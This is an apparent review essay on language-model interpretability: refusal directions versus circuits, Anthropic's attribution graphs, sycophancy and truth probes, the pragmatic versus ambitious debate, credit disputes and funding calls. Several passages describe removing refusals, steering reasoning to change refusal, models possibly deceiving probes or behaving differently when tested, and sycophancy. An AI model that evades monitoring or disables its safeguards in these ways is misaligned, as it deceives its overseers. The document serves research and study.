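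Attention gave better probes than MLPs in all 36 models, especially in the early layers. In all 18 chat models, MLPs did more of the writing of refusals than attention did, mostly near the end of the network. Harmful requests were already easy to distinguish in the base models, and chat training didn't systematically improve this. However, MLPs wrote refusals more strongly in every chat model than in its base model, and the median share of this writing that happened in the last quarter of the layers rose from 23% to 64%.

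Weng and colleagues also tested whether the two stages are connected. They patched early attention, which shifted the model towards or away from refusal, and then restored the later MLPs to their original outputs. This removed much of the shift, while restoring later attention layers instead removed considerably less. So early attention affects refusal largely through the later MLPs. This is a test of edges, although each edge connects whole groups of layers.

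These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Siu and colleagues, who found that attention makes the largest contributions to the refusal direction, because the two groups measured different things. Siu and colleagues studied what builds the direction in the middle of the network, while Weng and colleagues studied what raises the scores of refusal words, which mostly happens later. Attention may build much of the signal that late MLPs then largely turn into words. Weng and colleagues' measure also favours late layers to some extent, because it treats every layer's output as though it went straight to the vocabulary. That can't explain the whole result, since the same measure showed much weaker writing of refusal words in the base models.

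In six models that can reason before they answer, harmful requests remained distinguishable from harmless ones throughout the reasoning. But the MLPs added little to the refusal direction until just before the answer, when their contribution rose sharply. Because the reasoning comes before most of that contribution, this helps explain how an argument inserted into a model's reasoning could change whether it refuses, as it did in Reblitz-Richardson's experiment with GPT-OSS-20B.

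### Features upstream of refusal

Layers and heads show where the computation happens, but not what it is about. For that, researchers have used features.

The best-known example is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs. They build a graph by replacing the model's MLPs with a network of more interpretable features, similar to those of a sparse autoencoder. For one prompt and one output token, they then calculate how much each active feature contributed to the others and to the token. The graph's nodes are the features, and its edges are these contributions. The researchers can check a graph by suppressing a feature in the real model and seeing whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

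In one prompt, the researchers asked Claude for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude will advertise either product, but it refuses to advertise the two together because mixing them produces a toxic gas. Its refusals nearly always begin with "I", as in "I apologize", so the researchers traced the graph back from this word. They also looked at feature connections that hold across prompts. Features for particular dangers feed into features for harmful requests in general, which feed into features for refusing. Many of the danger features are also active on ordinary web text, while the features for harmful requests are mostly active when a user is talking to an assistant. In graphs for 200 harmful prompts, several dozen refusal features were consistently influential, and they fell loosely into groups by meaning.

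The three-stage structure comes closest to a readable account of $f$. It is also consistent with Weng and colleagues' explanation of how refusal arises. Sets of features trained only on web text contained very few for refusal, so Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model first learns about many kinds of harm and that later training connects them. They also suspect that the refusal direction found in other models may represent harm in general rather than refusal itself. Zhao and colleagues later ran experiments that separated the two, and their results favour the view that the direction represents refusal in the models they tested.

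Attribution graphs also cover refusals that come from ignorance. Claude apologises that it can't find a record of Michael Batkin, an invented person, when asked which sport he plays. Features for "can't answer" are active by default in any conversation with a user. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates features for known people, which suppress the default features and allow Claude to answer. When the researchers activated the features for known people in the Batkin case, Claude made up a sport. Unlike a direction for knowledge-based refusal, this circuit explains why a model sometimes invents an answer about a person whose name it recognises but about whom it has little information. In one case, Claude credited a well-known researcher with a paper he didn't write, and the features for known people were weakly active.

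The account is incomplete. Activating the features for unknown names was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, and many interventions had to be much stronger than a feature's usual activity. Attribution graphs also treat the attention pattern as given, so they leave out any computation that determines which tokens the model attends to. Goel and colleagues later found this kind of computation in the multiple-choice questions.

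Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, connected features to the refusal direction, which the Anthropic work did not do. In Gemma 2 2B, they calculated which change to the activations at layer 5 would most increase the refusal signal at layer 15, then looked for sparse autoencoder features that point the same way. For a question about getting a client to pay for a service, the top features included one for danger and one for scams. Adding the scam feature to the prompt's activations made the model refuse and explain that it would not help scam people. Adding the refusal direction also produced a refusal, but with a vaguer reason. For a prompt about hugging, features for sexual content raised the refusal signal, and features for greetings and social gestures lowered it.

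This is the kind of information the chatbot developer in the "kill the lights" example needs, but it comes from only three handwritten prompts, and Lee, Breck and Arditi chose layer 5 arbitrarily. The model also answered all three prompts normally, so the method could only identify concepts that would have triggered a refusal if they had been strongly active. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues used interventions to identify features that cause refusals in two open chat models, and tested them on several sets of harmful requests. The features that Joad and colleagues compared across 11 kinds of refusal come from the position where the model is about to reply, so they describe the decision more than the interpretation of the request that leads to it.

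### Truth and sycophancy

Nobody appears to have traced a circuit that writes or reads the truth direction of Marks and Tegmark or the sycophancy vector of Panickssery and colleagues. Existing results are partial and concern related behaviours.

The closest thing to a circuit behind a truth direction is the mechanism that Goel and colleagues describe for ordinary multiple-choice questions. One feature marks the correct option, another signals that an answer is needed, and certain heads match the two and copy the option's letter forward. So we know which heads use this truth-like feature. But the feature serves only to distinguish between the listed options, and the researchers didn't compare it with a truth direction or explain how the model computes which option is correct. Ravfogel and colleagues did explain how a truth direction can arise, but in a one-layer model.

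Research on sycophancy has traced the behavior to earlier parts of the model. Chen, Ying and colleagues found early heads that carry a user's stated opinion and are part of a circuit for agreeing, and they didn't use a sycophancy vector to find them. It isn't known whether those heads also write the standard vector, but somebody could find out by calculating shares as Siu and colleagues did for refusal.

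### Which side do the results support?

In one important respect, the work on refusal supports the researchers who look for directions. Steering vectors found by different methods produced refusals through largely the same edges, whereas they could have worked through unrelated ones if they had produced refusals by disrupting the model. Lee, Breck and Arditi also traced back from the direction and found sensible concepts such as scams and infectious disease. The direction helped the search by giving researchers a starting point halfway through the network. In 2023, Arditi and Obeso had to work from the first word of the reply.

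It supports the demand for circuits at least as much. Experiments that only add or remove a direction could not have shown that models distinguish harmful requests before they learn to refuse them, or that later training mostly strengthens writing to the refusal direction. Weng and colleagues report that harmless requests that models wrongly refuse produce a stronger harm signal than other harmless requests, and usually more writing to the refusal direction too. A developer who wants fewer of these refusals therefore has reason to examine how the model processes the request as well as how readily it refuses.

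The findings so far fall well short of a circuit like the induction head. The downstream circuits contain hundreds or thousands of edges, and the upstream results come from other models and describe the parts differently. Anthropic's graph for the bleach and ammonia prompt runs from the request to the first word of the reply, but it covers only one prompt, omits how attention patterns arise, and isn't tied to a refusal direction. Nobody has yet used any of these circuits to predict which new harmless questions a model will refuse.

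## Is a circuit needed before a direction counts as understanding?

Circuit researchers can't yet predict which new questions a model will refuse, but they have two arguments for tracing mechanisms, and both would hold even if steering worked perfectly. First, a researcher who looks for directions may find only the concepts she thought of. Second, she can't tell from the direction alone when it is about to stop working. Researchers who study directions reply that safety work needs detection and control, that directions already provide some of both, and that large networks may be too complex for anyone to reverse-engineer.

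### Concepts that nobody thought to look for

A researcher can't use a difference in means to find a concept she hasn't already named, because she has to sort her examples by that concept first. Sharkey and colleagues give this as a reason for reverse engineering, because models may use concepts that people lack, and a search that starts from human concepts will miss them.

A commenter on an AI safety forum imagined a model that monitors a physical system and has a direction that tracks entropy. A researcher who has never learned thermodynamics notices that the activation along this direction rises when the system warms up, so she labels it "temperature". When the activation also rises as two gases mix, she decides that the direction must stand for several unrelated things, because she has no word for the one thing it tracks.

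However, some methods find directions without starting from a named concept. Sparse autoencoders produce thousands of directions, which researchers name afterwards. The researcher in the example had found the right direction and still misread it. A circuit would help her, because tracing what feeds into the direction and what uses it would give her more clues than a list of inputs that activate it. But circuit searches also start from human choices, since somebody has to pick the behaviour and the pairs of prompts to compare. Pandey and Chen's group chose different pairs for sycophancy and seem to have found heads with different functions. The argument therefore supports methods that don't start from a named concept, including some that look for directions.

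It is also less pressing for refusal, truth and sycophancy, because researchers already know which behaviour they care about. The harder problem is that the model may group cases differently from the researcher, as Llama seems to do with sycophancy about facts and about opinions.

### Failures without warning

The second argument is about reliability. Researchers have found real failures similar to that of the film-review direction that tracks exclamation marks. Truth probes missed sycophantic lies, and Joad and colleagues found that removing the safety direction left many other kinds of refusal in place. In both cases, the researchers discovered the limit through testing and could not have identified it beforehand from the direction itself.

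One reply is that engineers often manage without this kind of knowledge. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes the view that AI is an engineering discipline, and that such disciplines advance through concrete results rather than "understanding". A more moderate version is that, at this early stage, gathering messy evidence is more efficient than pausing to work out deeper theories. Medicine offers some support. Doctors had good evidence that aspirin relieved pain, and they prescribed it for about seventy years before John Vane explained how it works.

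That evidence came from patients much like the ones who would later take the drug. A developer can't count on her tests being that similar to real use, because users will send her chatbot requests that no test contained, and some will design requests to get around its safeguards. A model might also behave differently when it detects a test. The less the tests resemble the situations that matter, the more a developer would gain from knowing the mechanism.

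So far, though, researchers have rarely got such warnings from circuits either. Anthropic's account of how Claude handles unfamiliar names comes closest, since it explains why Claude sometimes invents answers about people it only partly recognises. For refusals of harmful requests, this advantage of circuits has mostly not been shown yet.

### The case for a higher level of description

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and co-wrote the paper on representation engineering (Zou et al., 2023), thinks hope in mechanistic interpretability is misplaced. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that language models are complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through weak, nonlinear connections. Such systems have properties that a few components in isolation don't have. Scientists usually study them through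 large-scale patterns, and Hendrycks and Hiscott want AI researchers to do the same. They call representation engineering "top-down" and mechanistic interpretability "bottom-up", as the 2023 paper did.

They argue that mechanistic researchers want a description of a huge model to be both detailed and short enough for a person to grasp, and that these goals conflict. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, one could probably have built a far smaller model instead. A short explanation will also omit the edge cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and risks often arise in those cases.

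The argument about size is convincing if the aim is to explain an entire model in a paragraph, but researchers who study refusal want to explain one behaviour. A two-step description of the induction circuit covers almost any pair of tokens. A network can contain short procedures like this alongside a store of facts too large to summarise.

The argument about edge cases is harder to answer, but it applies to directions as well. In Llama 3.1 8B, a direction has 4,096 numbers, while the model has about 8 billion parameters, roughly two million times as many. If compression loses edge cases, a direction should lose nearly all of them.

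Researchers who look for directions can reasonably reply that they don't use the direction as a substitute for the model. When a researcher measures the refusal signal for an unusual request, the model has already run all its earlier layers on that request, and the direction only tells her where to take the reading. In the notation of the film-review example, the model computes $f$, including whatever $f$ does with edge cases, and she reads off $z$. This is a strong defence of directions as instruments, but they still don't explain the model, because everything that handles the edge cases is in the part she hasn't described. She also still has to check whether $z$ is right in those cases.

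Hendrycks and Hiscott also note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove entire layers. They infer that researchers can learn much less from individual components than from the organisation between them. Circuit researchers could accept this, since a circuit's edges describe that organisation. But redundancy makes circuits harder to find and test, as Arditi and Obeso discovered when Llama 2 kept refusing without the six heads they had identified.

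### Weather and psychology

Hendrycks and Hiscott draw analogies to meteorologists, who don't track every molecule, and psychologists, few of whom try to explain behaviour neuron by neuron. Both observations are true, but they support a narrower conclusion than the one in the essay.

Traditional weather models divide the atmosphere into cells and use physical laws to calculate how the pressure, heat and moisture in each cell affect its neighbours. The cells are far larger than molecules, but they still act on one another in an organised way, so the model describes a mechanism by the definition Williams and colleagues use. A direction is more like a barometer. A falling barometer is a useful sign of bad weather, but it doesn't explain why the pressure fell. The weather analogy therefore supports leaving neurons out of an explanation, but not the steps between cause and effect.

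Physicists can also explain why forecasters can ignore individual molecules: averages over very large numbers of them follow their own laws. Researchers have no comparable theory of when an activation's position along one direction is enough to predict what a language model will do. Steering experiments provide some evidence for individual behaviours, and the answer varies between models.

Hendrycks and Hiscott could make a better argument from more recent weather forecasting. Machine-learning systems now match or beat the physical models on many measures, although they learn from past weather instead of calculating with the laws of motion, so good prediction evidently doesn't require a description of the mechanism. But these systems learned from decades of records of a single atmosphere. Nobody has comparable records for a new language model, and the failures that most worry safety researchers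 may never have happened before.

The comparison with psychology fits directions more closely, because psychologists do explain behaviour through traits and moods, and a persona vector resembles a trait score. But psychology is a discouraging precedent for detecting deception. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves point out that experts can't fully work out another person's inner monologue from outward behaviour, and that drivers often can't say why they chose one parking space over the next. If researchers could understand AI only as well as psychologists understand people, a capable model could probably mislead them. Researchers have a better chance of detecting deception than psychologists do, because they can record every activation and repeat an experiment with one number changed. Hendrycks and Hiscott would presumably answer that access to billions of numbers isn't the same as understanding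 them. The refusal circuits found so far support that answer, since they are large and incomplete.

### The track record

Hendrycks and Hiscott's other main argument is that, after more than a decade of effort, the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent". Some of their examples are weak evidence against circuits.

One example is saliency maps, which Olah had contrasted with circuits when he named the field. A 2020 paper found that these maps barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values, but circuit researchers had already rejected this approach. Two other examples, visualisations of what activates a neuron and a 2021 study of BERT, show that a neuron's apparent meaning can be misleading. In the BERT study, a neuron seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, and then to quite different kinds when the researchers switched datasets. This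 is a good reason not to treat neurons as the units of a circuit, and many researchers now use features instead.

Their example from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, is more damaging. Researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding a group of components involved in one task. Those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so they were at best part of the explanation. Tan ran into the same problem with the refusal circuit in Gemma.

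The months of work are less of an obstacle than they were in 2023. Barez and colleagues describe automated systems that find circuits and, more recently, explain what their parts mean. But a model that writes the explanations can repeat the same mistake across everything it analyses, and people may struggle to check so much output. Automation also doesn't help with circuits that stop working when the prompt changes.

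Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, one tool within mechanistic interpretability. Its researchers had found that these tools were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages. The essay's opening overstates the change by saying that DeepMind was giving mechanistic interpretability a lower priority, though a later paragraph describes the announcement accurately.

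That baseline was a linear probe, so an ordinary direction outperformed features from an autoencoder. The result favours direction-finders who start from labelled examples. It bears on circuits only indirectly, because attribution graphs use features from similar networks, and doubts about the features also apply to the graphs. DeepMind's interpretability team made a broader change later in 2025, when it announced that it had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. Hendrycks and Hiscott were wrong about the March announcement, but they described a shift that the team was making.

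### Does usefulness validate an explanation?

Arditi and colleagues presented the refusal direction partly as evidence that knowledge of a model's internals can be useful in practice. When they announced the result in April 2024, people online discussed whether it was useful and, if so, what that would prove.

Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, wrote that it was "first and foremost" interpretability work and not directly safety work. The team wanted to check their techniques and their understanding of the model by seeing whether insights about its internals were useful on a real task. He thought they had tentatively succeeded, though less than he would have liked.

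One critic replied that refusal was a real task, but that the result didn't improve on existing methods. Developers and attackers could already remove refusals by fine-tuning a model. The critic suspected that someone who wanted to remove refusals and had no attachment to interpretability would still choose fine-tuning. The result therefore didn't make the critic more confident that the techniques were sound.

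The researcher Rohin Shah objected that the choice of target mattered. It is easy to find a feature for Arabic text when searching a model for anything interpretable, but Arditi and colleagues had picked one of a fairly small number of practically important behaviours and found something interesting about it. Shah argued that this counts against an extreme "streetlight effect", in which researchers find results only because they look where it is easy to look. The critic accepted that this made the result slightly better.

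Another researcher, Lawrence Chan, was more worried about self-deception, because interpretability researchers can easily misread the evidence and believe they have discovered something profound. He saw two protections. One is to build an explanation from the ground up, with strong evidence at every level of detail, which is very hard in deep learning. The other is to achieve something difficult and new on a real system. Even if the theory behind the achievement turns out to be wrong, it was "real enough to produce something of value". When the critic asked how this applied to the refusal result, Chan said he was defending the choice to study refusal in general. He didn't think the result was better grounded than other work on steering and probes.

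Nanda's side later got some support on usefulness. A member of the team pointed out that people had published more than 2,000 models altered with a variant of the method. The team member took this as a sign that the method beat fine-tuning in some respect, but admitted not knowing why people preferred it. The number of models doesn't show how the two methods compare under controlled conditions, and people may prefer this one simply because it is convenient, needing little computing power and no training run.

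The exchange conflated two standards. The critic was asking whether the direction is a better tool than the alternatives, and Nanda was asking whether it supports the team's picture of the model. A direction can be the better tool and still provide little evidence for that picture, because an intervention can work through a route the model doesn't normally use. An accurate explanation can also have no practical use yet. Practical success makes it less likely that the researchers have found nothing, which was Chan's main concern, but it doesn't establish that they have described the model's own computation.

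### Directions, autoencoders and prompts

AxBench, the concept benchmark introduced earlier, made the kind of comparison the critic wanted. Its original 2025 experiments, on two Gemma 2 models, compared several ways to detect a concept in a model's activations and to steer the model towards it. Prompting, which means asking the model to include the concept, worked best for steering, followed by fine-tuning. Methods based on directions, including the difference in means, worked best for detection. Sparse autoencoders weren't competitive on either test.

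Barez and colleagues likewise write that prompting often outperforms methods that intervene on a model's internals. But they add that models can follow instructions less reliably as a conversation gets longer. They also note that a prompt leaves the underlying model unchanged, so an attack that gets around the prompt exposes whatever the model could do before. Steering while the model runs also leaves the underlying model unchanged, so the original behaviour returns once someone removes the vector.

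These results suggest that controlling behaviour is not enough for a direction to count as understanding. If it were, an instruction such as "be honest" would often count as a better explanation of honesty than a steering vector, and hardly anyone would call the instruction an explanation. To provide understanding, a direction must reveal something about the model that a prompt doesn't.

A direction can count as understanding without a circuit when a researcher uses it to read activations. For example, a researcher can use Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction to find that a model has refused a request that its activations represent as harmless. Prompting the model could only produce another answer, which might be wrong or misleading. Directions also did well on AxBench when used to read activations.

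AxBench and DeepMind's test both started from concepts that the researchers had already named. Neither tested whether a sparse autoencoder can reveal a concept nobody has named, which is its main attraction. So the results are good evidence that a researcher who wants to detect harmful intent should train a probe, but they don't answer Sharkey and colleagues' argument.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

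By late 2025, interpretability researchers openly disagreed about whether to keep pursuing complete explanations. Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued for *pragmatic interpretability*, and Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argued for *ambitious interpretability*. Barez and colleagues compare the two in a larger classification of research programmes.

Pragmatic researchers start from a safety problem and measure their progress on a proxy task, which stands in for the problem they can't yet study directly. In one such exercise, researchers gave a model a hidden goal and several teams audited the model to discover it. The exercise stood in for finding a goal that might arise by itself in a future model. Because the teams used different techniques, researchers could also compare the techniques. Pragmatic researchers use steering vectors and probes, but also prompting and monitoring of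 a model's written reasoning, and they keep whichever methods work.

Barez and colleagues cite control of refusal as a success of this approach, but note that such interventions aren't designed to explain fully how a model produces its behaviour. Nanda's position is notable because he co-wrote the 2021 framework for transformer circuits. Pragmatic researchers see a circuit as one more thing that might help with a problem, and don't require one before they call the work interpretability.

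Ambitious researchers want to reverse-engineer the model into a theory that predicts what it will do. Gao thinks partial understanding can't guarantee the safety of future systems, because it can't rule out hidden failures or deception. He accepts that current tools fall far short. He plans to start with loose measures of success, improve the methods until they do well on those, and then adopt stricter ones. One measure is whether a description of a feature lets someone predict when it will be active. Another is whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour, with no loss of performance.

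The table gives the main points of Barez and colleagues' comparison.

| | Pragmatic | Ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Safety interventions now, without complete understanding | Complete causal understanding, whatever the cost |
| Measure of progress | Performance on proxy tasks | Faithful explanations that predict behaviour |
| Main tools | Steering vectors, probes, behavioural tests | Circuit discovery, with increasingly strict tests |
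| Expected time to impact | Short | Long |
| Scalability | High | Low |
| Robustness to deception | Medium | High |

The last row contains the main argument for the ambitious programme, but its ratings are judgements rather than measurements. "High" describes what a complete explanation would offer, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the programme's results still come mainly from small, controlled settings. "Medium" may be generous to probes, since Cooney found that every activation-based detector did much worse on models trained to lie. The row therefore compares existing tools, whose weaknesses are known, with an explanation that nobody has yet produced for a large model.

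Directions are badly suited to showing that a model contains no computation of a given kind, such as deception. Suppose a developer runs a deception probe on her chatbot for a month and it never raises an alarm. She has learned that the chatbot's activations didn't show the pattern she trained the probe to recognise, but it might still have deceived someone in a way that produces a different pattern. More probes could cover more patterns, but to show that the model contains no deceptive computation, she would need an account of all the computation that could affect its answers. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend the ambitious approach to researchers who mainly want to guarantee the absence of harmful behaviour in the long run, and the pragmatic approach to those who need safety measures soon.

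Most claims about refusal are more modest, and how much of the mechanism a developer needs to know depends on which claim she wants to make. If she only wants fewer refusals, she can turn down the direction and test whether it worked without knowing the circuit. To learn which part of a request raised the refusal signal, she needs evidence like the upstream features that Lee, Breck and Arditi found, which didn't require a complete circuit.

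Some researchers hope to reduce the work needed for a complete explanation by changing the models themselves. For example, they train networks in which most weights are zero, so that each part connects to only a few others and the circuits are easier to trace. Barez and colleagues describe this as a practical change made in pursuit of the ambitious goal of complete understanding, and think it unclear whether it can achieve that goal.

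## Did the label affect credit and funding?

Researchers who trace circuits and researchers who look for directions compete for the same students, workshop places and grants, so the word "mechanistic" could matter even to people who don't care how it's defined. Researchers have argued over credit in two public disputes, and calls from workshops and funders show what kinds of work they invited.

### An older field objects

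Yonatan Belinkov is a professor at the Technion and a founder of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models. When Zou, Phan and colleagues released *Representation Engineering* in 2023, he wrote on social media that he was excited to see it but that it "fails to engage with a large body of work on these topics". According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he meant about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines.

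The forum post *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering* makes a narrower complaint about the Representation Engineering paper's method for reading concepts. Training a linear probe is a well-known technique, and in the paper's own comparison a probe seemed to read a concept just as well as the new method. The post adds that one experiment isn't much evidence, and that a probe might need more examples. If the post is right, the paper contributed more through the range of concepts it covered and its work on control than through its way of reading activations.

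Saphra and Wiegreffe treat Belinkov's complaint as part of a wider conflict between the older field and the mechanistic interpretability community. But the complaint was about whether newcomers had read the existing literature. It can't have been about who was using the label, because Zou and colleagues had explicitly placed their work outside mechanistic interpretability.

### The dispute over the refusal result

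In April 2024, Arditi's group announced the refusal direction in a forum post, ahead of the full paper. Dan Hendrycks and Andy Zou, who had co-written *Representation Engineering* in 2023, then made a similar complaint about the group's work. Hendrycks posted a comment from Zou, who wrote that a section of *Representation Engineering* "shows exactly this" and pointed to a demonstration published with that paper's code.

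Arditi agreed that making a model refuse by adding a vector was not new. He thought the new result was that his group could reliably stop models from refusing while keeping their text coherent. The section Zou had cited covered one model and reported an intervention that strengthened refusal. The demonstration, which Arditi hadn't known about, did weaken refusal, but only for one prompt on one model. He also argued that the earlier vectors didn't represent refusal, because they distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with about 90% accuracy even when added text had stopped the model from refusing.

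Zou replied that strengthening and weakening refusal are the same operation with opposite signs, so either one shows that a single direction can control refusal. He added that knowingly leaving out the most closely related experiments is generally considered plagiarism or citation misconduct, although the norms for a blog post are weaker. He also said that people on both projects had discussed the 2023 paper months earlier.

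The exchange is easy to misread today because the first comment changed after Arditi replied. That comment originally alleged duplication. The sentence "This should be cited" came later, and it makes Arditi's reply look like a refusal to cite the paper. Arditi added a note to explain this and called the request for a citation "highly reasonable".

Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher who knew everyone who wrote the post but hadn't worked on it himself, criticised both sides for assuming bad faith. He thought that Arditi's group had originally handled credit poorly, and that Zou and Hendrycks deserved thanks for improving the post instead of the downvotes they received. But he rejected the accusation of plagiarism and the claim that the earlier section showed exactly the same thing. He wrote that changing an experimental setup and scaling it to larger models was valuable original work.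 He was harsher about the edit, which he thought was made in bad faith because it disguised an accusation as a request.

Arditi apologised for the omission. The group removed the section on how to cite the post and added one on related work. There, the group wrote that the 2023 paper overlaps significantly with its results on causing refusals, but reported none on preventing them. The group added that its findings reinforce Zou and colleagues' argument that studying representations may be more productive than studying circuits. Neel Nanda publicly agreed that the earlier work was highly relevant and promised to cite it. Hendrycks then wrote that fair and reasonable coverage would resolve the matter.

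The complaint about the missing citation was justified, but the claim of duplication was too strong, because one demonstration on one prompt doesn't establish an effect across 13 models. The two sides also disagreed about whether the result was the idea that one direction can control refusal or a reliable intervention that works across many models. Zou and colleagues had published the idea first in a paper, but not the intervention. The idea may have been older, since another researcher pointed to their own earlier forum post on steering refusal, which they believed was the first. That researcher considered the new work novel compared with both the post and Zou and colleagues' paper.

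The earlier poster thought people should be free to share informal research updates without a full literature review. Hendrycks answered that they then shouldn't expect anyone to cite those updates. Otherwise, he argued, it would make sense to post daily notes just to claim ideas first. He added that forum users often ganged up on him when he raised academic standards, perhaps because it felt like "an outside community imposing things". Months earlier, Belinkov had criticised Hendrycks's paper for neglecting the academic literature.

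Neither the complaints nor the main replies depended on whether either project was mechanistic, so the dispute is evidence about how loosely connected groups assign credit, and only indirectly about the label.

### Two communities with similar methods

Saphra and Wiegreffe explain such conflicts through the history of two communities. By 2016, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were publishing analyses of what language models represent. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and in 2020 the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) added a separate interpretability track to its main conference.

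The mechanistic community began in research on image classifiers, where Olah's approach was new because most researchers relied on saliency methods. When his group turned to language models in 2021, other researchers already studied attention heads, probes and individual neurons, and often intervened on them to test for causal effects. Saphra and Wiegreffe call the resulting split between the two groups a historical accident.

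Many of the newcomers came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They had often joined because of arguments that language models might threaten humanity's survival. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some people in AI safety opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers didn't know the community was growing, and its members may have assumed that NLP researchers were absent from the forums because they weren't interested.

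This history helps explain why people labelled similar methods differently. In a popular 2022 guide, Nanda wrote that mechanistic interpretability "feels distinct", citing its culture and research taste. He classed activation patching as mechanistic and credited it to the 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues on editing facts, but he didn't class the paper itself that way. Two other groups had already applied patching to neural networks in 2020. The NLP researcher Jacob Andreas remarked in 2024 that the difference seemed to lie mainly in the authors' social networks.

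Directions have a similar history. In 2013, the word2vec papers popularized studying word meanings by adding and subtracting vectors. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace steering vectors to this research. They list Marks and Tegmark's paper on truth and the refusal paper by Arditi's group among later work that relies on the same additive structure, yet they class both papers as products of the mechanistic community. The refusal project came out of MATS, a training programme that they describe as a key entry point for newcomers.

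If a label depends on who someone knows, it can also affect who gets credit. The mechanistic community's popular guides often start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, so a student who learns the field from them may never see older papers. The student could then fail to cite those papers without intending to slight anyone. This plausibly explains complaints like Belinkov's, but Saphra and Wiegreffe support the explanation with examples and social media posts, and don't compare how often the two communities cite each other.

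### Why academics adopted the word

By 2024, many NLP researchers were calling their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest practical reasons. Professors want students, and Sasha Rush of Cornell Tech had observed that incoming PhD students were most excited about mechanistic interpretability. Charities linked to effective altruism had given millions of dollars in grants for it, and student societies at elite universities discussed it over free meals. Using the word also signalled that a researcher wanted to take part in the field's discussions.

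Adopting the word didn't merge the communities. Mechanistic researchers preferred general machine-learning conferences and their own workshops, although Belinkov publicly invited them to submit to BlackboxNLP and the ACL conferences. The ACL's preprint rules, which have since changed, had discouraged some of them.

The two researchers who wrote this account have published in the older field, so they have an interest in how people tell its history. They still credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular. They also warn that some of the funding could disappear if people in AI safety lose faith in the approach.

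### What the workshops invited

The first academic workshop on mechanistic interpretability took place in July 2024 at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Barez, Chan and colleagues, defined the subject as "reverse-engineering trained neural networks to understand their learned algorithms and internal structure", which sounds like a description of circuits. But the workshop's call for papers also welcomed anything that authors could convincingly argue would advance the field, and an announcement said the work didn't have to be "traditional". The organisers accepted the refusal paper by Arditi and colleagues, which had set circuits aside.

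Later calls used broader definitions. NEMI's *New England Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Series*, a regional event in 2024, had "mechanistic" in its name but invited submissions on "all aspects of interpretability". The second international workshop, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) at the NeurIPS conference, called for papers that "advance our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them", a description that can fit work on probes as easily as work on circuits.

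That workshop drew more than 600 people. In *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno proposed a third workshop for ICML 2026. They defined the field as "the study of how neural networks function" and planned the programme around the debate between pragmatic and ambitious approaches. The call in the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) covered topics from theoretical foundations to applications.

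Researchers who look for directions have had access to these venues from the start, and the organisers have moved towards the broad senses of "mechanistic" that Saphra and Wiegreffe described. The refusal paper also appeared at the main NeurIPS conference in 2024, so its academic recognition didn't depend on a workshop with "mechanistic" in its title.

### What the funders asked for

In 2021, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) published its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, offering up to $1 million per proposal over up to two years. Olah wrote the section on interpretability and asked for research that would help "reverse engineer" trained networks into algorithms that people can understand. He expected most of this research to resemble his own work on circuits, but was open to other ideas.

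Olah reasoned that developers can test for safety problems they anticipate, but need to understand a model's algorithms to catch the ones they don't. A probe for a concept that researchers have already named isn't well suited to catching unanticipated problems. His three main research directions were finding features and circuits, scaling the approach to larger models, and dealing with neurons that respond to several unrelated things. He acknowledged that the field had achieved little so far. Researchers had reverse-engineered about 30% of the neurons in the best-understood network, an image classifier, and the largest known circuit had about 50,000 parameters.

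The same funder's next large call was much broader. In 2025, Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months on 21 areas of AI safety research. The list of areas, which Coefficient Giving now hosts, mentions both steering and probes. It cites Zou and colleagues and Arditi and colleagues in a request for research on whether steering generalises better than prompting or fine-tuning. This topic falls under "applications of white-box techniques" (methods that use a model's internals), which the funder called one of its favourite areas.

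The call covered probes in a separate section on monitoring activations. The funder was especially interested in detecting falsehoods. It preferred probes that detect when a model is about to state something false over probes like Marks and Tegmark's, which classify statements the model reads. It added that, as far as it knew, nobody had yet shown such monitoring to be useful for realistic oversight. Applicants in both areas had to compare their methods with strong alternatives, such as prompting or fine-tuning. Circuit researchers could also apply under a section on small, simplified networks, which included further attempts at complete reverse engineering.

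Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, had meanwhile shown an interest in how researchers define the field. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compiled the 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues on behalf of Schmidt Sciences. The review defines the field broadly.

In its 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences offered between $300,000 and $1 million per project for methods that detect deceptive behaviour in language models or steer them away from it. The call described supervised probing as the best current method of detection. Mechanistic analysis was eligible if it served the same aim, and research on new ways to train sparse autoencoders was eligible only if it measured the effect on monitoring or steering.

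| Call | Money on offer | Main aim for interpretability | Probes and steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, 2021 | Up to $1 million per proposal | Reverse-engineer networks into readable algorithms | Not among the three main directions |
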